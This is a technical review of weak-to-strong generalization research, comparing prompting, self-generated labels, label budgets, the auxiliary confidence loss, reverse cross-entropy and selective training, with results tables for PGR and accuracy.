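Selecting settings by their test scores also inflates the result by chance. If twenty settings are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best score will on average be about 1.3 points above the true value. With a gap of five points, that adds 0.26 to PGR without any improvement in the student. A separate validation set with correct labels would remove this inflation, but the researcher would still be using information that the imagined supervisor lacks.

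Burns and colleagues held some models and datasets back from tuning, which is a defensible procedure outside the laboratory too. People could tune a method on questions they can answer and then apply the same settings to questions they can't. This works only if good settings carry over, and Shi and colleagues found that the best filtering threshold differed between tasks. The difficulty has become more pressing now that AI agents run such experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set.

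### Prompting the strong model

PGR measures improvement over the weak supervisor's score. It would be zero for a student that had no ability on the task beyond what it learned from the weak labels, and also for one that could already answer correctly but lost that ability in training. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring what the strong model can do without finetuning.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested zero-shot and five-shot prompting on seven of their NLP tasks. In zero-shot prompting, the model received a short instruction, such as to respond with 1 if an answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In five-shot prompting, it also received five examples with correct labels. Both methods did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest models. At that size, five-shot prompting was competitive with finetuning on correct labels for many tasks.

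When the weak supervisor labeled the five examples, accuracy was lower than with correct labels and improved with better supervisors. For the largest students, including the GPT-4-sized model, prompting with five weak labels still matched or beat naive finetuning on the full set of thousands, although finetuning with the auxiliary confidence loss generally did better than either. The models probably needed only enough labels to identify the task and gained little from the rest.

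The chess models could already suggest moves after pretraining, so students could be compared with the same model before finetuning, a stricter baseline. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse on the puzzles than this baseline. Such a student can still have a positive PGR if it beats its supervisor, even though weak supervision made it worse at the puzzles.

Prompting also beat naive finetuning in the mathematics study by Yang and colleagues. If prompting counts as a way to train the student, Llama 2 70B has a PGR of 0.67 with four of Gemma 2B's solutions in its prompt, compared with 0.08 after naive finetuning. Readers who saw only the finetuning result might underestimate how much the 70B model could improve.

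But poor zero-shot accuracy does not show that a model lacks the knowledge. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 base models often did no better than guessing, even with a carefully optimised prompt. The same models did far better on the same tasks after finetuning on labels they had generated themselves.

### Labels from the strong model itself

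Wen and colleagues' method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with unlabeled questions and searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another. Given many claims labeled true or false, the model should be able to predict each label from the others if the labels follow a concept it has already learned, such as mathematical correctness, but not if they are random.

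The score for a set of labels is

U = αP − I

P is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives each label when it sees the other labelled examples. I counts simple logical contradictions between labels, such as marking two different answers to one question as true, or marking response A as better than B and B as better than A. α sets the balance between P and I. The contradiction count is needed because a model can easily predict labels that are all the same.

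No computer could try every combination of labels for a dataset of realistic size, so the method builds a set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an old one, and assigns the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. It looks for contradictions and changes labels to remove them.
4. It keeps the new set if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it sometimes keeps the set anyway, less often for larger falls and less often as the search goes on. This helps the search escape from a bad early guess.

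The researchers then finetuned the pretrained model on the finished labels. They tested the method on three classification tasks: whether an answer is true (TruthfulQA), whether a solution to a maths problem is correct (a version of GSM8K), and which of two responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The method matched training on correct labels on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and beat training on crowd workers' labels on Alpaca. On TruthfulQA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 did as well as it did with correct labels, while the 8-billion-parameter version fell moderately short, so the method seems to work better with more capable models.

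Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results so close to those with real labels, so they repeated the runs on a copy of the data with the labels removed. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code on a different base model. Accidental use of the labels is therefore an unlikely explanation. The comparison with correct labels is a more serious concern, because it used as many examples as would fit in the model's context, which was 160 for Alpaca. That is a low ceiling if the model would have kept improving with thousands of labels.

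They also tested the model on deciding which of two blog posts a man had written, a task it did better than people. Five annotators labelled the test examples with 60% accuracy. The model reached 80% with its own labels, as it did with correct ones. Prompting with human labels gave much worse results, but there were only 48 of them and 53.8% were right, which is close to chance. The comparison shows that the model had an ability its human supervisors lacked. It is weaker evidence of what a larger set of human labels could have elicited.

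In a larger trial, Wen and colleagues used a variant of the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on them. Reinforcement learning against this reward model produced an assistant that matched, on average, one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. These scores came from a production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they don't directly measure what users preferred.

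The method still needs people to write the task description, choose the questions and decide what counts as a contradiction. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls the search unsupervised but the whole training pipeline semi-supervised. The paper treats coherence as regularisation, meaning a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Labels to which the pretrained model assigns high joint probability have a short description under that model, and the paper argues that no better starting preference is available in practice. This resembles the Bayesian explanation of weak-to-strong generalization, in which the student's prior outweighs the supervisor's errors, but coherence methods rely almost entirely on the prior.

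The method can't recover an arbitrary preference from the model's prior. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. A model's general idea of good poetry wouldn't favor poems that mention the sun, and a coherent set of labels based on some other idea of quality would score just as well.

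### Correct labels for easy questions

Burns and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalization in a set of side experiments, with correct labels throughout.

Chess puzzles suit the purpose because the website rates their difficulty by how well people solve them. The researchers trained models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on all puzzles and on those rated 2000 or more. Across all puzzles, the models did well and beat their zero-shot performance. They often improved even on puzzles rated 1500 or higher, which were somewhat harder than the training puzzles. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did about the same as without finetuning, or slightly worse. Correct labels on easy puzzles therefore helped only up to a certain difficulty, and an average over all puzzles would have hidden this limit.

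The NLP datasets have no difficulty ratings, so the researchers defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that could consistently get it right. They kept the number of training examples fixed and gradually raised the maximum difficulty. Accuracy generally rose as harder examples were included. Every label was correct, so supervisor errors did not cause the lower accuracy on easier training sets. Large models often did well even when trained only on easy examples.

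They also asked GPT-4 to judge which of two questions was easier and trained on the easiest 30% or 50%. The preliminary results were good, but GPT-4's ratings did not always match other measures of difficulty. For instance, it tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context sometimes made them easier for small models, so some test questions classed as hard may not have been hard.

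The chess result is more relevant to supervision because the ratings come from people and the test includes problems far above the training range. But it covers only one game, and a puzzle that is hard for a person may be easy for a model. The experiment shows that easy labels can raise the average score without improving results on the hardest cases, but not how much easy labels would help on other tasks.

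### A small budget of correct labels

In most real projects, people could get some correct labels by paying experts or spending longer on each question. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked how to divide a fixed budget between a few correct labels and many weak ones. In their main setting, a correct label costs one dollar and a weak label ten cents. These prices are fictitious, and Mallen and Belrose expect correct labels to cost far more in the situations that matter.

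The models were the same as in EleutherAI's replication, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. The student first trained on weak labels and then on a separate set of correct ones. Training in each stage stopped based on performance on a validation set. The labels in those sets counted towards the budget, which makes this a fair stopping rule when correct labels are available.

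The table gives the best average accuracy on three question-answering datasets, in per cent, for this two-stage method.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 | All |
| $65 | 70 | All |
| $257 | 77 | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82 | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87 | None |

With very small budgets, it was best to buy only weak labels. With medium budgets, combining weak and stronger labels was better than buying either kind alone. At $257, the best mix split the money roughly equally between the two. At $1,025, weak labels were still 30% of the labels bought but only about 4% of the spending. With the largest budgets, weak labels were no longer worth buying.

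Mallen and Belrose improved on this in two ways. Placing two weakly labelled examples in the prompt during finetuning raised accuracy by up to 5 points. Alternatively, they used the correct labels for the examples the student was least certain about after the first stage. With a budget of $257, this gave 79% accuracy instead of 77%, a difference close to the variation between seeds. Prompting alone helped this 8-billion-parameter student little. Its accuracy stayed at 58% at every budget, in line with the poor prompting results for smaller models in 2023.

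Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, 1,024 correct examples did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o mini needed only ten examples to reach 92% accuracy, but it had already been trained as an assistant. That training may have made its knowledge unusually easy to elicit with exam questions, so size alone may not explain the result. If the trend holds, weak labels are much less useful for large models wherever people can produce even a few correct labels.

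Burns and colleagues had seen a related benefit from combining weak and correct labels. When they finetuned a model on weak labels and then trained a linear probe on correct ones, accuracy reached 78%. A probe trained on correct labels without the weak-label finetuning reached 72%, and full finetuning on correct labels reached 82%. Finetuning on weak labels had made the right distinction easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model's own answers still contained errors.

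The accounting in these experiments excludes the labels used to train the weak supervisor. In Mallen and Belrose, that supervisor had trained on 8,000 correct labels, far more than the strong model needed to do well directly. This setup makes sense if the small model stands for a person who already has some competence. It would not make sense as a practical training method, because anyone with those 8,000 labels could train the strong model on them.

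A small set of correct labels might be more useful as the independent check that EleutherAI called for than as training data. With 100 labels and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so the check could detect a severe failure but couldn't distinguish between two similar stopping points. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is still about 1.3 points, although comparing two models on the same questions is more precise.

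### Whether the weak labels did any work

If prompting, self-generated labels or ten correct examples can match a weakly supervised student, the student's ability may simply have been easy to elicit, and the weak supervision may deserve no credit. I think this is mostly true of the largest models on familiar language tasks, and Burns and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their prompting results.

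The reply is that easy elicitation was the proposed mechanism from the start, so a student that needs very little indication of the task is a success. The simpler baselines undermine a different claim, that thousands of weak labels gave the student information it could not have got otherwise. An experiment in which five labels work as well as the full set can't support that claim.

If two methods match near a well-trained ceiling, the knowledge was easy to elicit, whereas a match far below the ceiling means neither method elicited much. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found the second pattern with a small Qwen supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student, where most tuned baselines, including zero-shot prompting and unsupervised elicitation, had a PGR of only about 0.2.

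The remaining gap in such cases may exist because the student has knowledge that none of the methods can elicit, or because the ceiling model learned something new from its correct labels. EleutherAI leaned towards the second explanation for its own tasks. None of its changes to training consistently improved on the plain method, which suggested that plain training might already elicit nearly all of the student's knowledge. The failure of a few alternatives is weak evidence for that, since a better method might still exist. But if plain training does elicit nearly all of it, a PGR below 1 partly reflects what the ceiling model learned from the correct labels, and no weak supervisor could be expected to close the gap.

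Better supervisors may produce better students only because their labels do less damage. Llama 2 70B did worse after training on Gemma's solutions than it did when prompted, and more accurate solutions would have hurt it less. Weak supervision has helped only if the student outperforms the strong model's best result without weak labels, whatever the student's PGR.

Prompting may also be an unfairly strong baseline today. Burns and colleagues suspected that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model has already seen. Prompting might not elicit superhuman abilities that appear in no human text, in which case weak labels could be more useful than current comparisons suggest. They left this conjecture for later work to test.

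The poems about the sun show most directly what a supervisor can add. The model could detect the word, but it had no information that anyone cared about it. Even carelessly made labels, some of them wrong, would have provided evidence of that preference that no search for coherence could find. Much of what people want from an assistant is probably closer to ordinary ideas of helpfulness than to a private taste in poetry, which would explain why self-generated labels did well on Alpaca. When people's wishes differ from what a model would predict, their labels add information that isn't in the model, but a benchmark built from common knowledge can measure little of that benefit.

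## The auxiliary confidence loss and other uses of the student's own predictions

The auxiliary confidence loss includes the student's current answer in its training target, so weak labels are less likely to override what it has already learned. Burns and colleagues got their best results on the NLP tasks with this loss, so the case for better training methods depends heavily on whether the loss works elsewhere.

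### Mixing the weak label with the student's answer

On a two-way question, the ordinary loss is cross-entropy. If q is the target probability and f is the probability that the student gives to "correct", then

CE(q, f) = −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

The loss is lowest when f equals q. Training changes f by adjusting the raw score from which the model calculates it, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that score is f − q.

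The confidence loss adds a second cross-entropy term:

L = (1 − α) CE(w, f) + α CE(h, f)

Here w is the weak label and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The student's hardened prediction, h, is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms are equivalent to a single one with a mixed target:

L = CE((1 − α)w + αh, f)

Suppose the weak label is 0.3 and the student's prediction is 0.8. The ordinary loss pushes the student's score down by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. With the confidence loss and α = 0.5, the student's prediction hardens to 1 and the target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, which reduces the downward push to 0.15. If training on this example continued, the student's prediction would settle at 0.65, lower than before but still on the opposite side of 0.5 from the weak label.

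The target in this example is 0.3 + 0.7α, which reaches 0.8 when α is about 0.71. Above that weight, the student moves away from the weak label instead of toward it. Burns and colleagues used a maximum weight of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. At 0.75, the target in this example is 0.825.

The formula is the same whether the student or the supervisor is right. If the student's answer in the example is wrong, the weak label is correct and the loss helps the student keep its mistake. On a two-way task, a student is more accurate than its supervisor exactly when it is right in more than half of their disagreements. The loss should therefore help a student that is already clearly more accurate than its supervisor, but it could entrench errors in one that isn't.

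### The warm-up and the threshold

At full strength, the loss gives the weak label little influence. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the student predicts "correct", and the supervisor's label is 0, meaning "incorrect" with complete certainty. The target is then α, which is at least 0.5 at either of the maximum weights. Training on that example alone can lower the student's confidence in its answer but can't reverse the answer. Training on other examples still can.

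Burns and colleagues therefore started with α at 0 and raised it steadily to its maximum over the first 20% of training. Early on, the target can still favor the weak label when the student disagrees with it. When α is 0.2, for instance, the target in the earlier example is 0.44, on the supervisor's side of one half. If the maximum weight applied from the first step, training would reinforce answers the student gave before it had learned the task.

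Burns and colleagues also adapted the threshold to each batch of 32 examples. Because they had balanced the classes, they set it so that exactly half of the student's predictions hardened to 1. With a fixed threshold, a student that initially favoured "correct" could harden most of its predictions to 1 and train itself to favour "correct" even more. Balancing the predictions this way had little effect for most models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few cases.

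The balancing also introduces some errors. Even with a balanced dataset, the number of correct items in a random batch of 32 differs from 16 by about two on average. A perfect student would therefore receive about two wrong hardened labels per batch, on the examples where it was least sure. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the class proportions from the weak model's predictions. They consider the balancing practical only for tasks with few classes, so the method doesn't directly apply to written solutions or other long answers.

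### The original result

The jump in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% came with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On many datasets the student almost reached the ceiling. Smaller students did slightly worse with the auxiliary loss than with naive finetuning. The loss also sometimes had little effect or hurt performance when supervisor and student were close in size, or when larger models did worse on a dataset even with correct labels.

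The largest students had more capacity and also a higher maximum α, the weight on the confidence loss, so the trend with size may be partly due to α. Varying α at each size could separate the effects of α and capacity.

Burns and colleagues also checked whether the loss worked for the reason they intended. They measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer on test items. After naive finetuning, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student had copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss lowered agreement mainly on the items the supervisor got wrong.

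In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with its supervisor less often than it was correct. On a two-way task, this happens only when the student copies fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss also reduced overfitting to weak labels. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping training at the highest true accuracy, rather than using weak labels to decide when to stop, raised PGR by 15 percentage points with naive finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

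Burns and colleagues tried several generic ways of limiting how closely the student fits its labels: stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA, a loss designed for noisy labels, and random noise added to the weak labels. None produced a significant improvement, though they had not fully tuned these methods. The results suggest that using the student's own answers helped in a way that limiting imitation alone did not.

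The loss depends on the student's answers differing from the supervisor's. In one test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt stating whether the weak model thought the answer was correct, so that the student could easily copy its supervisor. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with naive finetuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with roughly 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The loss still helped on several tasks, but the uncertainty on its average was ±0.108, so the average gain could well be zero. The loss reinforces the student's own predictions, so when those predictions copy the weak labels, it reinforces the copying. This test is an extreme case of imitation saliency, and it suggests that the loss may offer little protection when human errors are easy for a model to predict.

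### EleutherAI's test

EleutherAI compared the confidence loss with ordinary cross-entropy on its open models, using α = 0.5 and setting the threshold at the median of the student's last 32 predictions. The confidence loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets that had a gap to recover.

The auxiliary confidence loss did better on 16 of 21 datasets. If it made no difference, at least that many wins would occur only about 1.3% of the time, but this calculation ignores the size of each difference. EleutherAI used two tests that account for size, a one-sided paired t-test and a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences. The p-values were 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual cut-off of 0.05. For the Wilcoxon result to be this weak with 16 wins, the differences must have tended to be larger on the five datasets where the auxiliary loss did worse. EleutherAI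 concluded that there was only weak evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset.

This test can't refute the jump from 25% to nearly 80%, because the student was far too small. If compute scales with the square of parameter count, as EleutherAI assumes, and GPT-4 has 2 trillion parameters, then Llama 3 8B used roughly 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute. In the original experiment, the loss also had little effect at about that scale, so the two results are consistent.

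EleutherAI's metric, ROC AUC, could also have missed part of the effect. A loss that balances the student's answers might improve accuracy by moving the cut-off between the two classes, and ROC AUC does not depend on that cut-off. The test is still evidence against using the confidence loss by default for students of this size, because the loss hurt performance on some datasets and its average benefit was uncertain.

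### A wider gap with open models

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* comes closer to the wide compute gaps at which the loss originally worked best. Its student was Alibaba's Qwen-14B, and one of its weaker supervisors was OpenAI's GPT-2. If this was the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, the compute gap is roughly 13,000-fold by EleutherAI's rule. That is about 50 times EleutherAI's gap but far below the widest one in the original experiment. The other supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, gives a much smaller gap.

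The table shows accuracy in per cent on three of the original NLP datasets: SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension).

| Supervisor | Dataset | Weak | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 89.7 |
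| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 89.7 |

With GPT-2 as the supervisor, naive finetuning had a median PGR of 0.21, close to the original 0.25. The confidence loss raised the median only to 0.27. On BoolQ, it left the student less accurate than its supervisor.

The results with GPT-2 as supervisor fit the idea that the loss amplifies an advantage the student already has. The naively finetuned student beat GPT-2 by 13 points on SciQ, 5 on CosmosQA and 1 on BoolQ, and the confidence loss changed the student's accuracy by +4.3, +1.4 and −3.7 points. On BoolQ, the student was right in only slightly more than half of its disagreements with GPT-2, so there was little for the loss to amplify. The pattern doesn't hold with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, where the loss helped on BoolQ but not on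 CosmosQA, although the student's initial advantages on the two were almost the same.

This is evidence that a wide gap alone does not produce the near-complete recovery seen in the original experiment, but it does not refute the original result. Three datasets are too few to represent the original 22, and a 14-billion-parameter student is much smaller than the largest one in the original experiment. The paper also describes α as fixed, usually at 0.5, while Burns and colleagues used up to 0.75 for the largest students. Neither this study nor EleutherAI's repeated the original combination of a tiny supervisor and a GPT-4-sized student, so neither independently confirms the largest gain.

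### Other ways to use the student's predictions

EleutherAI also tried leaving the student's prediction soft, so that the extra term penalises entropy, a measure of how undecided the student is. The soft and hardened terms act most strongly on different examples. If the student predicts 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5, the hardened term has a target of 1 and pushes the student's score up by 0.45 before multiplying by α, while the entropy term pushes it up by only about 0.05. Hardening therefore has its greatest effect on near ties, which is one reason the choice of threshold can matter.

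Burns and colleagues had also tried an entropy term. It helped when they trained only a linear probe, but generally did worse than the confidence loss when they finetuned the whole model. Their experiments with such terms also gave negative results on very unbalanced data and when they left out the balancing step.

EleutherAI's confidence-window loss instead skips examples on which the student is already confident and trains on the weak labels for the rest. This keeps weak labels from changing the student's confident answers, without reinforcing those answers. Neither this loss nor the entropy version was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.

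Burns and colleagues also tried multiplying the weak model's and the student's probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With a weak label of 0.3 and a student prediction of 0.8, this gives a target of 0.63, close to the 0.65 from the confidence loss. Unlike the confidence loss, this product loss does not need to compare examples within a batch, so researchers could perhaps adapt it to written answers. In preliminary experiments, it beat naive finetuning on two NLP tasks but did poorly compared with the confidence loss.

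After training, a student can also relabel the whole training set. EleutherAI did this twice, each time training a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B on the new labels. If the first student is better than its supervisor on the training data, a second one that copies it perfectly should be no worse, and it might also drop some of the remaining errors. Performance did not consistently improve, and Zhou and colleagues found that a similar step made their student worse. EleutherAI expects that with enough repetitions, the labels would drift towards whatever pattern is most natural to the model, whether or not it matches the intended task.

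EleutherAI then tried to find the student's knowledge in its internal activations. It trained two kinds of probe on activations from the middle layer of the pretrained model, with weak labels as targets. One was a logistic regression and the other a nearest-neighbour method, which labels an example according to the 50 most similar ones. EleutherAI used the probes in three ways:

- as classifiers in place of a finetuned student
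- to remove the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak label
- to replace all the weak labels with the probe's predictions

All three did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the probes occasionally beat the student on individual datasets. A third filtering method, which also uses activations to find mislabelled examples, did no better. None of the layers or regularisation strengths tested was clearly better than the others. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the knowledge that would make these methods worthwhile. EleutherAI cautioned that its negative results might not apply to larger models.

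Burns and colleagues also tried filtering by confidence, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak supervisor was most confident. This helped when weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached around 70% to 80%.

### Reversing the loss

Cross-entropy is asymmetric, so exchanging the roles of the weak label and the student's prediction gives a different loss. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, studied this reverse cross-entropy:

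RCE(w, f) = −f log w − (1 − f) log(1 − w)

For a weak label of 0.3, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student also predicts 0.3. Reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student predicts 0, so it trains the student to give the supervisor's preferred answer with complete confidence. The confidence loss also trains the student to be more certain, but of its own preferred answer.

The two losses nevertheless treat a confident student similarly. Reverse cross-entropy pushes the student's score by f(1 − f) × log((1 − w)/w). With the student at 0.8 and the weak label at 0.3, the push is 0.14 downward, almost the same as the 0.15 from the confidence loss. With the student at 0.99 and the same weak label, it is less than 0.01, compared with 0.69 under ordinary cross-entropy. Reverse cross-entropy therefore barely moves a student that confidently disagrees with the weak label, but it never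 pushes the student further from that label.

Xu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the student's expected error, measured by cross-entropy against the correct labels:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − RCE(w, f) + entropy of f + residual

Each term is an average over examples and over repeated training of both models. If the other terms are held fixed, lower entropy in the student's predictions lowers the limit, which gives some theoretical support to the confidence loss. But the other terms also change. The residual grows with the distance between the student's predictions and the truth, so a student that becomes confident in wrong answers may gain nothing. Xu and colleagues have not proved when the residual becomes small for cross-entropy.

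One test of reverse cross-entropy shrank every weak label towards 0.5 without changing the supervisor's preferred answer. With a shrinking factor of 0.1, a label of 0.3 becomes 0.48. Students trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly lost accuracy as the labels shrank, while those trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even at a factor of 0.001. This shows that reverse cross-entropy can work with an underconfident supervisor, but it gives little evidence about a supervisor that is wrong more often, because shrinking the labels doesn't add errors.

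Xu and colleagues then combined the two losses in two ways. A switching loss uses the reverse version on examples where the supervisor is least confident and ordinary cross-entropy on the rest, while a weighted sum uses both on every example. They compared these combinations with the confidence loss on several tasks, including preference data. The table gives percentage accuracy on Amazon product reviews, which the student classifies as positive or negative, and on ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 categories. For ImageNet, AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised two student networks pretrained without labels.

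| Task and models | Ordinary | Reverse | Confidence loss | Switching | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Qwen-1.8B to 7B | 95.5 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| Reviews, Qwen-1.8B to 14B | 95.9 | 96.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Reviews, Qwen-7B to 14B | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| Images, AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 61.7 | 44.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Images, AlexNet to ViT-B/8 | 66.7 | 54.6 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 68.4 |

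The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy by 0.3 to 0.6 points on the reviews. With 1,000 test reviews, the standard error of one accuracy score is about 0.6 points, so these results are weak. Xu and colleagues also reported the best of six settings for the confidence loss, four for switching and five for the weighted sum, which favours those three losses over the ordinary one.

The differences were larger on images. The confidence loss added 1.4 points for one student and switching added 3.4, but neither helped the other student. Reverse cross-entropy alone lowered the two students' scores by 17 and 12 points. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the reverse loss only for two-way classification, and these results suggest that using it alone with many classes is risky.

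### Choosing when to use the weak label

All these losses use the probabilities the student gives during training to set how far to trust it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead trains a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer. To get training data for the classifier, the researchers prompted Qwen-14B with questions from ARC, a set of science exam questions, and checked its answers. On the target task, the student trains on its own answer if the classifier gives it more than an 80% chance of being right. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions in the batch.

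The table compares the PGR of this method with that of several losses, all with Qwen-14B as the student. Guo and colleagues designed the adaptive loss for image models in 2024, and it adjusts according to the discrepancy between soft and hard labels. Reverse KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence equals reverse cross-entropy minus the entropy of the student's prediction, so it is lowest when the student matches the weak label. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric alternative.

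| Method | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Product loss | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Adaptive loss | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Reverse KL | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
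| Jensen–Shannon | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Selective training | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Reverse KL was the only alternative loss that beat naive finetuning in all six columns, although some of its gains were tiny. The adaptive loss did worse than naive finetuning in four of them. It was designed for images but tested here on language tasks, so these results don't show how well it works on images.

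Selective training had the highest PGR in every column, but it also used correct labels that the other methods did not have. In one of the paper's comparisons, the researchers trained the student on the ARC classifier task alongside the weak labels, but did not use the classifier to choose any labels. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, this alone raised PGR to 0.64 on SciQ, 0.33 on BoolQ and 0.30 on CosmosQA. This was about three quarters of selective training's total gain over naive finetuning on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and just over a third on CosmosQA. The extra training with correct labels therefore seems to explain much of the improvement, with the rest coming from choosing and adjusting the labels.

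Using correct labels from another task is reasonable when people can label only some tasks reliably. The two tasks don't seem to need closely matched subjects, since training the classifier on CosmosQA or on Winogrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, gave similar accuracy on SciQ and BoolQ.

The more serious limit is that the classifier's judgement transfers poorly to some other datasets. The researchers measured how often it ranked a question the student could answer above one it couldn't, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained on ARC scored 89% on SciQ, slightly below the 92% for one trained on SciQ. On Winogrande it scored 64%, compared with 73% for one trained on Winogrande. On the GSM8K maths problems it scored 48%, no better than guessing, while a classifier trained on GSM8K reached 69%. The student therefore had some usable information about which maths problems it could solve,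 but training the classifier on correct answers to science questions was not enough to extract it.

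## Reward models trained on weak preference labels

Reward modelling gave the poorest results in the original experiment, and it is the task closest to how developers train assistants. Later work has tested whether weakly supervised reward models perform well on unfamiliar data, and what happens when a model trains on weak preference labels.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Preference data records which of two responses someone preferred, but a reward model has to give each response its own score. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

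p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to both leaves p unchanged. Training minimises

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

With human labels, q is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. Weak supervision changes only q. The weak supervisor, a smaller reward model trained on human choices, scores both responses, and the same formula turns the difference between its scores into a q between 0 and 1.

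Suppose the student gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, so that p is 0.69. If a person chose A, the loss pushes the two scores further apart, with a gradient of 0.31. If the weak supervisor gives A a probability of only 0.55, the loss pushes them closer together, with a gradient of 0.14. Training on this pair alone with the weak label would shrink the difference from 0.8 to 0.2, so the student would still rank A first.

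Researchers usually measure pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. In reinforcement learning, a response with a much higher score gets much more reinforcement than one with a slightly higher score. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of these score differences, so two reward models with the same accuracy could produce different assistants.

### OpenAI's results on ChatGPT preferences

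Accuracies on the ChatGPT data all fell between roughly 60% and 72%. Naively finetuned students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap, so they gained about one percentage point at most. The largest student in the headline reward-model comparison was a GPT-3.5-level model, whereas the NLP tasks and chess used GPT-4 as the student.

People often disagree about which response is better, which may explain why even the ceiling was low. This explains the low performance gap recovered (PGR) less convincingly, because label errors that are unrelated to the models' errors shrink all the accuracy differences by the same factor. For example, suppose the recorded choice matches the truly better response 80% of the time. True accuracies of 70% for the supervisor, 71% for the student and 80% for the ceiling would then appear as 62%, 62.6% and 68%, and PGR would be 0.1 in both cases. Noise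 could lower PGR if the ceiling model learned subtle habits of the raters that the student couldn't learn from a small supervisor's labels, but this is a guess.

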